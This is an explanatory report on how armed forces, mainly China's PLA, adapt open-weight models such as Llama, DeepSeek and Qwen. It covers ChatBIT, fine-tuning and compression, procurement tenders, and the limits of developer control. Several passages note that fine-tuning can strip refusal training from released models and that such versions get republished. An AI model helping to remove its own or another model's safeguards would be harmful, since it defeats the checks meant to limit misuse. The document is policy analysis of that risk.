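# Military use of open-weight AI models and what their developers can control

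## Open weights, military uses and the kinds of evidence

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Examples include Llama, from the American company Meta, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their developers publish them for general purposes such as writing, translation and programming, and businesses, universities and hobbyists build on them. Armed forces and arms makers also adapt them to analyse intelligence, support commanders, recognise targets and coordinate drones. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of Chinese military intelligence written for the security company Recorded Future, describes an early case. Researchers from China's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, needing only the model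 file from Meta, to build a tool called ChatBIT for open-source intelligence (the analysis of news, social media and other public material). They described it in a 2024 paper.

### Downloading a model and using one through a service

A large language model is trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. It turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every word fragment that could come next. The weights are the numbers that govern this arithmetic. Training adjusts them gradually, and by the end they hold nearly everything the model has learned. They are stored in an ordinary computer file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two gpt-oss open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

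Many people use a closed AI model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud partner's. Every query goes to those servers, so the developer can record it, screen it with filters outside the model, limit how many requests a customer sends and close the customer's account.

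Someone who downloads an open-weight model has their own copy, so their queries stay on their machines and nobody can withdraw access. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it acknowledged that a determined attacker could retrain the models to get past their refusals, and that the company could not add protections or revoke access afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but that copies already stored or posted elsewhere survive. The host of a closed model can correct a flaw for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. If the model runs on an isolated military network, which has no internet connection, the developer will not even learn that it is in use.

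The contrast is less clear in practice. Cloud companies also offer open-weight models as a service, in which case the cloud company can see the traffic, though the developer usually cannot. Providers of closed models see queries but do not necessarily know what the answers are used for. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that these providers have a narrow view of real downstream uses, and note that customers have overridden the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning services that the developers sell.

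Open weights give a defence ministry control that the developer would otherwise keep. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government with the weights in hand no longer depends on a vendor's usage policy, finances or cleared staff. The argument was made against the background of the US government designating Anthropic, a developer of closed models, a supply-chain risk in February 2026. Grogan's point holds for the version the government already has, but the government still needs somebody to publish the next one, and it accepts a lag behind the best closed models. Bengio and colleagues put that lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months. A lag of a few months may hardly matter for sorting reports or drafting summaries.

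People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that most developers publish the weights but not the training code or data. Strictly, an open-source model also needs a licence that allows use for any purpose. Meta's Llama models meet neither requirement, since Meta withholds the training code and attaches conditions to use. The missing code and data are a small obstacle for a military user, who can run and adapt a model without them. They matter more to an outsider who wants to know what the model learned from.

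Fine-tuning, retrieval and distillation come up throughout the military cases. Fine-tuning changes a finished model's behaviour by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a collection of military reports. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, software searches a database and gives the model the relevant documents along with the question. Retrieval addresses a complaint that Haver found in the Chinese military's newspaper in August 2024, that large models can query only their training data and cannot replace current intelligence. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities even if its developers never had the teacher's weights.

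Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely, in fewer bits, so that the model can run on smaller hardware. OpenAI stored most of the gpt-oss weights at 4.25 bits per parameter. The larger model would fill about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, but the quantised version runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller model, with 20.9 billion parameters, runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

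### Four military functions

Intelligence analysis is the military function closest to civilian office work. Analysts have more text, in more languages, than they can read. A model can translate it, pick out names and events, summarise it and answer questions about it. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, conclude that the ability to summarise and generate text directly supports many military applications. This is awkward for developers because little of this work looks dangerous, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent will still summarise a hundred news items about a foreign fleet's movements.

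Command and planning covers software that assembles reports into a picture of the situation, ranks options, drafts plans or runs simulations. It is usually called decision support because a commander still decides. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, gives the US Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta as examples. Such software usually combines several models with databases and maps, so an outsider can learn little from a system's name about whether it includes an open-weight model.

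Target recognition means finding and classifying objects, such as tanks or radars, in images from drones, satellites or other sensors, and often tracking them from frame to frame. Swarm coordination means dividing tasks and routes among many uncrewed vehicles that act together. Probasco and colleagues found one Chinese request for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

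Recognising a target on board a drone calls for a different sort of model from the ones described so far. The drone's computer has little memory and power, and it must process many images a second. Engineers therefore tend to use small vision models, which take in an image and return boxes with labels such as "vehicle" or "person". Such a detector may have a few million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the smaller gpt-oss model. It does not converse and is not trained to refuse requests, so it has no counterpart to the safeguards that developers build into language models. The two kinds of model can work together, for example with a language model on a ground computer assigning tasks while a detector on each drone looks for the target. But a finding about one kind does not automatically apply to the other, and it is often unclear which kind is involved when news reports mention only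 "AI drones".

### What each kind of evidence proves

Armies seldom publish which AI models they use, so outsiders infer this from documents and objects. These vary widely in strength as evidence, and this section presents them from the weakest sign of military use to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Named researchers worked on the idea and reported a result | Whether any military unit wanted it, or whether it works outside the laboratory |
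| Patent or patent application | An institution described a design and sought rights over it | Whether anyone built it |
| Tender | A military body wants to buy a capability | Whether a usable product followed |
| Awarded contract | A named supplier won the order, often at a stated price | Delivery, quality and use |
| Trial or exercise | A working version exists and people have tried it | Performance against an enemy, and the numbers in service |
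| Recovered hardware | The component reached the battlefield | How well it worked and how common it is |
| Confirmed operational use | A force employs the system in real operations | Often, which model is inside and how far commanders rely on it |

Most of the public record on China falls in the upper half of the table. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records in 2025 but could not establish whether all the products in them existed. It warned that a patent does not necessarily indicate operational technology. Nor does naming a model in a patent show that the inventors used it. Haver describes a 2024 application from an institute of the Academy of Military Science that lists Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow. Google DeepMind developed these three models but never released them, so the inventors can hardly have used them. The diagrams in another application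 repeatedly show OpenAI's logo, but Haver could not tell whether the inventors had used anything made by OpenAI.

A tender is firmer evidence of demand, though only of demand. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 tenders from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, but could not say which led to working systems. Contract awards also identify the seller. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Contracts of that size can pay for a prototype or a software licence, but rarely for equipping an army.

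Haver found hundreds of probable references to generative AI in Chinese military procurement records, but only three likely cases of buying, or trying to buy, the technology for intelligence work. Fifteen more were plausible, but the documents contained too little detail to confirm them. Recorded Future follows the US intelligence community's standards for expressing probability, so a "likely" purchase is an analyst's judgement from partial records. Terminology adds further uncertainty, since Chinese documents often mention a "large model" without making clear whether it is generative.

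The people who write these documents also have reasons to make their systems sound better than they are. Haver's method statement warns that those who develop or sell such tools probably have an incentive to exaggerate their effectiveness and play down their faults, and the same caution applies to academics. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Even if the timing is right, it measures only the speed of the assessments, not their quality.

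Secrecy, by contrast, makes public records understate military use. McFaul and colleagues gathered only public, unclassified notices, and they expect their count to fall well short of what the PLA buys. The most sensitive systems are the least likely to appear in an open tender. A sparse public record and a boastful brochure are therefore both weak evidence of whether a force uses a model.

### Which controls, at what moment, against whom

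Before release, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test what the model can do, train it to refuse certain requests and try to make that training hard to undo. It can also write a licence, and it can withhold the weights or give them to a few approved users first. After release, it can enforce the licence in court, ask hosting sites to remove altered copies, and look for traces of its model in other people's products. It can monitor queries and close accounts only where it still runs the model as a service.

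How much any of these measures achieves depends on who is using the model. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of a released model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published tricks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build systems around it, and well-resourced actors have money, computing power and private data comparable to the developer's own. Tse and colleagues come from the research organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, so the company is describing a loss of control over its own products. Haver found a patent from a Chinese state arms maker in which a "military" language model is based on ChatGLM, an earlier Z.AI model.

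A large army belongs in the fourth group, and a smaller one can hire a contractor from the third. Releasing the weights also gives every group access at once, and Tse and colleagues observe that a capable team can strip out the safeguards and republish the result for everyone else. A measure that stops a lone amateur may therefore take a defence ministry an afternoon to get around, or may not affect the ministry at all, because it wants only translation and summaries. Assessing each control therefore requires narrower questions than whether it makes a model "safe": does it act before or after the developer releases the weights, and would it stop, slow or even detect a state that has the weights, its own engineers and no need to ask permission?

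## How a general model is adapted for military work

A state that has downloaded a model's weights still has to turn a general chatbot into a tool its analysts can use. This usually means choosing a base model, gathering military text, fine-tuning the model on it, connecting the model to a database, compressing it, installing it on an isolated network and testing it, in that order. ChatBIT, a Chinese tool for open-source intelligence, illustrates several of these steps. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) described it in the journal *National Defense Technology*. Four of the paper's six authors were staff at two civilian universities, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

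### Choosing a base model

The base model has to be good enough for the job and small enough for the available hardware. In 2023 the 13-billion-parameter Llama was an obvious candidate. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported that this model beat the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single graphics processor. Llama was a weaker choice for work in Chinese. About four-fifths of its training data came from two collections of mostly English web pages, and Chinese was not among the 20 languages of Wikipedia that Meta included. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that Chinese researchers complained about this gap. A Chinese team starting today could avoid it by choosing a Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

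Sources disagree about whether the ChatBIT team used Llama 1 or Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues call the model "LLaMA-13B", a name from Meta's first Llama family. Cheung writes that the base derives from Llama 2, but the same passage says it was trained on one trillion tokens (word fragments) and cites Meta's paper of February 2023. Both details belong to Llama 1. Reuters' story circulated in several versions. Pakistan Today printed "an earlier Llama 13B", and The Japan Times printed "an earlier Llama 2 13B". Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, wrote that the team used a Llama 2 model released in February 2023, but *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey, lists Llama 1 under that date. Llama 2 followed in July. The researchers' own wording and the dates favour Llama 1. The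 difference hardly affects the engineering, but it matters for the licence because Meta released the two families on different terms.

Refusals are a small obstacle to using open-weight models for military work, even before anyone retrains them. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for tactical decisions in 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. The three large open-weight models refused between 2.9% and 5.1% of the time, and three small ones no more than 1.5%. The closed models refused more often, from 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 18.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Refusals were also rare in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military law and doctrine, though they tended to occur on weighty questions such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees.

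### Gathering military text

Zhang and colleagues collected about 100,000 dialogue records online. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that this was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in most models' training data. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a fine-tuning dataset against a pretraining one. Vicuna, a well-known chatbot that also started from LLaMA-13B, was fine-tuned on only about 70,000 conversations. But Pineau's doubt about how much new ability so little data can add is reasonable. A dataset of this size can teach a model the vocabulary and form of military answers, but it covers only a fraction of what an intelligence service needs to know.

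Good military text is scarce because public sources leave out much of what matters and the useful documents are often secret. Haver cites researchers at the Academy of Military Science who complained in 2023 that there were too few suitable texts on defence technology and that training models on state secrets was difficult. One difficulty is that a fine-tuned model can repeat parts of its training data. An army that trains on secret reports therefore has to treat the resulting weights as secret too, and cannot easily stop a user with a low clearance from extracting information that only a few people should see.

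Even with plenty of documents, developers still have to turn them into example questions and answers. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American company EdgeRunner AI automated this step when adapting OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for military users. One language model summarised each document. A second received the summary with one passage at a time and wrote several question-and-answer pairs about it. A third graded the pairs, kept the good ones, repaired those with minor faults and discarded the rest. This produced 1.6 million records, sixteen times as many as ChatBIT had. The method makes data easy to produce, but if the second model introduces a mistake and the third misses it, the finished model learns it as fact.

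### Fine-tuning and what it costs

In fine-tuning, the model processes each example and predicts the answer one token at a time. The training software compares the predictions with the sample answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory because the software stores several extra numbers for each weight it trains.

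Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. A language model's layers consist largely of matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the input. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) left each original matrix *W* fixed and trained a correction to it, the product of two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*. For an input *x*, the layer computes *Wx + BAx* instead of *Wx*. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where the rank *r* is a small number that the engineer picks. The two narrow matrices therefore contain *r × (d + k)* numbers, far fewer than the *d × k* in *W*. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

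LoRA works because adapting a model to a new task seems to require only a simple change to each weight matrix. Hu and colleagues found that it matched or beat full fine-tuning on most of their tests. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Cheung calls LoRA a crucial technique in Chinese adaptations of Llama and cites the ChatBIT paper as support, although that paper's abstract mentions only fine-tuning.

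The illustrative calculation below does not use the ChatBIT team's settings. It assumes a model with 13 billion parameters in 40 layers of width 5,120, the same dimensions as LLaMA-13B. (*Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023) lists the same layers and width for Llama 2 13B.) The engineer applies LoRA at rank 8 to two matrices in each layer and trains on 100,000 records averaging 500 tokens, or 50 million tokens. By a standard approximation, training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations, with about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out the adjustments.

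| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA parameters per matrix | 8 × (5,120 + 5,120) | 81,920 |
| LoRA parameters in the whole model | 81,920 × 2 × 40 | About 6.6 million, or 0.05% of 13 billion |
| Size of the weights at 16 bits | 13 billion × 2 bytes | 26 GB |
| Size of the weights at 4 bits | 13 billion × 0.5 bytes | 6.5 GB |
| Pretraining on one trillion tokens | 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² operations |
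| Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens | 6 × 13 billion × 50 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations |

Fine-tuning takes 1/20,000 of the computing that pretraining took. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the ratio depends only on the number of tokens, and each further pass over the data adds the same amount of computing. LoRA reduces the computing slightly because the software does not have to calculate adjustments for the fixed weights. The trained matrices would take up about 13 megabytes at 16 bits, small enough to send by email.

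A real case gives a less extreme ratio. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the university team's announcement of its Vicuna-13B model, training took one day on eight A100 graphics processors and cost about $300. That is roughly 190 processor-hours, about 1/700 of the 135,000 the announcement lists for pretraining LLaMA-13B. Even $300 would be trivial for a defence ministry. Hiring people who can assemble the data and judge the results is harder, and a team seldom gets the settings right the first time. FitzGerald and colleagues made more than 40 full fine-tuning runs. They found that training on small batches of examples disturbed the model's reasoning, and that adding artificially written reasoning to the data made the results worse.

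Fine-tuning does not stop models from inventing answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues said they built ChatBIT because existing models made up too much for direct use in military intelligence. But training on sample answers also teaches a model to answer in the same confident style when it lacks the facts.

### Adding retrieval

Retrieval lets a model answer from documents that the analyst can check. Software divides the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. It also converts the user's question into a vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors and adds them to the prompt. An army can add reports from the same day without further training, and can restrict each user's searches to documents they are cleared to see.

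Developers often combine fine-tuning with retrieval from a database. Haver found an example in a patent from a research institute of the arms maker NORINCO, which describes a military model based on ChatGLM. The model is fine-tuned on examples that military specialists check and supplement, and a separate vector database, updated in real time, supplies the latest intelligence when a user asks a question. *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* applies the same combination to the narrower task of identifying the names of people, places, equipment and other items in text. The paper starts from a small general model because labelled military examples were scarce, and reports good results with few resources.

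Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passage, or when the model misreads the right one. It also repeats any errors in the documents. Haver judges that the PLA is probably worried about foreign agencies planting convincing AI-generated material in the public sources its analysts read. A system that searches those sources automatically could quote a planted report and cite it accurately.

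### Compressing and installing the model

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights in the example are too big for most single consumer graphics cards. At 4 bits, they fit on a 16-gigabyte card with room for the user's documents and the model's working memory. A unit in the field may be able to run the model only at the lower precision.

Compression can reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends heavily on the model. Li and colleagues ran three small models, of three to four billion parameters, on a gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. They scored the quality of each tactical decision from 0 to 1 and measured how often the model's advice complied with the laws of war when a legal constraint applied. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits to 4 lowered its quality score from 0.17 to 0.10 and its compliance rate from 31% to 7.5%. The average answer still took 17 seconds, far over the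 five-second limit the researchers had set for battlefield use. These models were poor planners even before compression, so the result is better evidence about very small models than about how much a 13-billion-parameter model would lose.

Larger models can lose less performance. FitzGerald and colleagues expanded gpt-oss-20b's quantised weights to 16 bits for training, then compressed them again. On six general tests at three levels of reasoning effort, their adapted model did significantly worse than the original in only one of 18 comparisons. The tests mostly required short, checkable answers, which are easier to produce than the tactical plans in *WARBENCH*.

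Staff then install the system mostly by copying the weights, the database and the software that runs them onto the isolated network from approved storage devices. FitzGerald and colleagues give two reasons for running a model locally: an enemy can destroy a data centre or the connection to it, and security rules keep classified material off public networks. Nothing on the isolated network updates automatically, so the database goes out of date unless someone refreshes it, and the military has to find and repair faults on its own. LoRA makes repairs easier because a unit that already has the base model needs only a new file of a few megabytes.

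### Testing the result

Researchers at the Academy of Military Science warned in *Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control* that the intelligence failings of ChatGPT-like tools could have catastrophic consequences once the tools are built into command systems. Testing is supposed to find those failings beforehand, but the public evidence on ChatBIT is weakest on how it was tested.

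Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on military questions, using two kinds of automatic scores. BLEU measures how many of the words and short phrases in a model's answer also appear in a reference answer. ROUGE measures overlap in single words (ROUGE-1), in pairs of words (ROUGE-2) and in the longest sequence of words both texts share in the same order (ROUGE-L). ChatBIT led by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. The researchers concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information.

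The scores do not support that conclusion, because they measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. If the reference answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres", a wrong answer that changes 300 to 3,000 matches seven of the eight words, while the correct answer "It can hit targets 300 kilometres away" matches only two. A model trained on military dialogues will also tend to phrase its answers like other military dialogues, which alone could produce a lead of two or three points. Cheung gives two examples where ChatBIT answered better than Vicuna, one on the US Army Research Laboratory and one on a measure of weapons' effectiveness. But the researchers chose the examples, and Vicuna was a fairly weak model even in 2024.

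News coverage made ChatBIT look stronger than this. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* puts its performance at about 90% of GPT-4's. The figure comes from a comparison of another model, Vicuna, with ChatGPT. The Vicuna team had GPT-4 mark several chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". Cheung reported the figure as Vicuna's share of GPT-4's performance, and Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4". Those reports made it easy to attribute the 90% to ChatBIT itself. The public sources do not establish whether any unit uses ChatBIT, as Fortune (2024) also noted.

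EdgeRunner's tests are better, though they come from a company selling the product. Three US Army officers checked the questions in three of the four military test sets, and a former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth from scratch. Another language model graded the answers. Across the four sets and three levels of reasoning effort, EdgeRunner 20B beat GPT-5 three times, lost twice and tied seven times. A tie means only that the test could not detect a difference. On the cyber set, with both models at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B's error rate was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but 142 questions were too few to rule out chance. The other three sets came from a version of the pipeline that produced the training data, which may have favoured the adapted model even though the team removed near-duplicates. The US Army has built its own test framework, MilBench. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source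 Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes it alongside three successive versions of an Army model called TRACLM.

Answering questions about doctrine is also easier than applying it. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.8% on the legal and doctrinal questions in *ARMOR 2025*. In *WARBENCH*, where models had to propose a course of action, the later DeepSeek-V3.2 complied with the law in 82.2% of the cases where a constraint applied. *WARBENCH* found that most violations arose because the model never noticed the constraint. An army that tests its model only on questions and answers could easily miss such failures. The *WARBENCH* scores are weakened by the fact that the three models serving as judges were also tested, but the judges worked from checklists that military lawyers had written.

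Once the model is downloaded, none of these steps goes through its developer. Meta learned of ChatBIT from outside and could only call such use unauthorised. An integrator may still choose to involve a developer, for example by using a closed model to write training data. FitzGerald and colleagues involved one when they compared their model with GPT-5, a closed model, but an army could skip that comparison and still have a working system.

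## Intelligence and command systems in the Chinese military

PLA units have published tenders that name DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and other Chinese open-weight language models. The units want software that runs on these models for tasks ranging from drafting medical records to practising cyberattacks. The tenders are evidence only of demand, and the published counts of them are less reliable than they appear.

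### How many tenders there are

Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement documents of the PLA and Chinese arms makers up to late May 2025. The earliest document was from February, a month after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. Several references can come from one document, so there were fewer than 150 documents, but Haver does not say how many. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek* (2025) cites a State Department official who spoke of more than 150 procurement "records". The official may have had a separate count, but if the number came from Haver, it is too high for a count of documents.

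*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found "dozens" of separate documents from the previous six months in which PLA buyers explicitly asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, 50 DeepSeek documents would be roughly one in 90,000 of the about 4.5 million notices posted in six months. Most of the other notices presumably have nothing to do with software, so the fraction mainly reflects how much the PLA buys.

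A later account also overstates this count. According to Reuters, Cheung analysed several hundred PLA tenders of all kinds. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026), an article in The Diplomat, describes the same work as covering "hundreds of DeepSeek-specific procurement tenders". Reuters itself saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen.

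Probasco and colleagues collected a far larger sample of more than 9,000 requests from January 2023 to December 2024, but it is less useful for studying language models. They included requests that supported AI in almost any way, such as those for autonomous vehicles, virtual-reality platforms and data management. They did not count requests by technique, because many documents had too little detail or combined several techniques. The sample also ends just before R1 was released. Other researchers cannot easily check the examples, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld the citations.

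In April 2026 two members of that team, McFaul and Bresnick, described several DeepSeek tenders from 2025 in more detail in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They wrote it for a congressional debate on chip exports, picked examples that supported tighter limits, and gave no total. They also announced a fuller study by their employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), of the PLA's language-model purchases. CSET does not appear to have published the study by early December 2026.

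The newest tenders come from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China released in November 2026. Their seven-month inquiry dealt mainly with American companies that use Chinese models, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, rather than the military tenders. Both chairmen are Republicans who want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, and the tenders help their case. The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may know more than they published. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of the report by the news agency IANS, describes each tender.

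### What the buyers want

The table lists dated tenders that name an open-weight model. The three from 2025 come from McFaul and Bresnick, and the others from IANS.

| Date | Models named | Request |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Models for a military office network, which users could adapt locally |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | A cyber range for a unit in Anhui Province |
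| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Processors for a laboratory that models electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, extraction of key information, question answering, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Models for developing software and AI agents on a network without internet access |
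| 2 July, no year given | DeepSeek or Qwen | Drafting medical records, checking their quality and assisting with clinical decisions |
| 10 July, no year given | DeepSeek | A cyber range |

Most of the tasks on the August 2025 list are office work that a junior intelligence analyst might do. DeepSeek's main models at the time accepted only text, so the unit would have needed other software to compare images. The language model might have passed requests to that software and written up the results.

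The January 2026 tender concerns command, but the buyer wanted servers that would support development work with the two models, which suggests that the system was still unfinished.

The May 2026 document is a request for comments, in which a buyer asks suppliers for feedback on its plans before committing to a purchase. It is therefore weaker evidence than a tender, but it required all four model families to run entirely on an internal military network, which rules out any model that users can reach only through its developer's service. Naming four families also protects the buyer if one of the developers stops publishing weights or changes its licence. In the 2025 tenders that Reuters saw, DeepSeek had almost no competition. The 2026 requests suggest the PLA now treats the leading Chinese models as interchangeable, although there are only a few such requests and the committees chose which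 to publish.

A model's name can obscure its origin. If the laboratory's request of May 2025 was for DeepSeek's best-known model with 70 billion parameters, it was for a version of Llama, an American model made by Meta, that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's outputs.

Other requests are more aggressive. McFaul and Bresnick found one for a DeepSeek model to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems, and another for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. Some of these ambitions predate DeepSeek. Among the requests from 2023 and 2024, Probasco and colleagues found a plan to use a language model to gather material from across the internet and analyse the targets of influence operations. Other buyers wanted software to track world events and predict their course. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision support partly as a way to compensate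 for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This is worrying because weak officers are also less able to notice when the software is wrong.

Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Open-weight models suit such requests because the weights are free and a contractor can install a model and connect it to a database in that time, but could hardly train a capable one from scratch.

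Intelligence purchases are harder to pin down. The three that Haver judged likely all date from August 2024 to April 2025:

- An unnamed military or defence-industry body wanted a large model to process material from news sites and social media, answer questions about it and write reports.
- A body that probably belongs to the PLA wanted to detect early signs of disease outbreaks in online data. The company Zhongke Wenge came first in the bidding.
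- A research institute of the state shipbuilder CSSC wanted tools for preparing technical documents for a language model, including one that would work through an "OpenAI interface".

Haver takes the last phrase as a sign that the institute was likely seeking OpenAI's technology. But much of the software for running open-weight models copies the format of OpenAI's interface so that programs can switch easily between models. The institute could therefore have used the phrase to mean a Chinese model on its own servers.

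### One cyber range or two

A cyber range is a closed network on which staff practise attacking and defending computers. McFaul and Bresnick date the Anhui unit's notice to March 2025 and give the system's name as "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". Its required capabilities included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS quotes the same two phrases from the 10 July notice in the House report.

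Both notices probably concern one project, because their wording is identical. PLA buyers publish several kinds of document, including statements of intent, requests for quotations and open tenders, and they can advertise again if they find no suitable supplier. But there may be two projects. Probasco and colleagues noticed that the requirements for security systems at different bases were strikingly similar, so units may copy from one another or from a common template. The order of IANS's account also suggests that the July notice dates from 2026, 16 months after the Anhui notice. That would be a long delay for a single project, since the PLA often wants delivery within six months.

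The public accounts do not show whether there are one or two cyber ranges, because IANS names neither the year nor the unit. It is safer to count one and treat the second as unconfirmed.

### Who builds the systems

Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools that Cheung and Lau examined, but across AI contracts in general, a few state groups win often and many smaller firms win occasionally. McFaul and colleagues found that the biggest winners in 2023 and 2024 included CETC, CASC and NORINCO, the state groups that have long supplied the PLA with electronics, rockets and land weapons. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* reports that 1,560 organisations won at least one of these contracts, and only 338 won more than one. Close to three-quarters of those 338 were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership.

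Sun argues that the private firms have succeeded with DeepSeek because anyone can download the model. A supplier therefore gains nothing from owning a model, and the contract goes to whoever can customise DeepSeek and deliver it fastest, which small technology firms are good at. The argument is plausible and fits the short deadlines, but Sun bases it mostly on a single company.

That company is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a firm of 266 people that is cleared for classified work. Cheung and Lau report that it won one of the largest PLA contracts in their sample. Its defence contracts are worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), and all of them are for AI hardware. When 100 Trust provides a "DeepSeek system", it may therefore mainly be selling servers with Huawei processors that can run the model. The harder work of gathering military data and testing the model's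 answers could be left to someone else, or not done at all.

In February 2026 the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force banned 100 Trust from all military contracts for one year for submitting falsified documents in a bid. The ban shows that a contract can go to a supplier willing to lie to its customer, but Sun does not say what the documents concerned, so it does not prove that the company's AI products were faulty. Sun suggests that demand has outgrown the supply of competent contractors and reasonably concludes that counting contracts is a poor way to measure military capability.

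DataExa, one of two other companies that work on software, advertises a military model called Tianji and says it serves more than 70 military uses. It built Tianji on a platform that included ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM, an open model from the international BigScience project. In September 2024, it filed a patent application for fine-tuning a military model based on Qwen. Because DataExa has worked with four model families, it could probably replace any one of them without much trouble.

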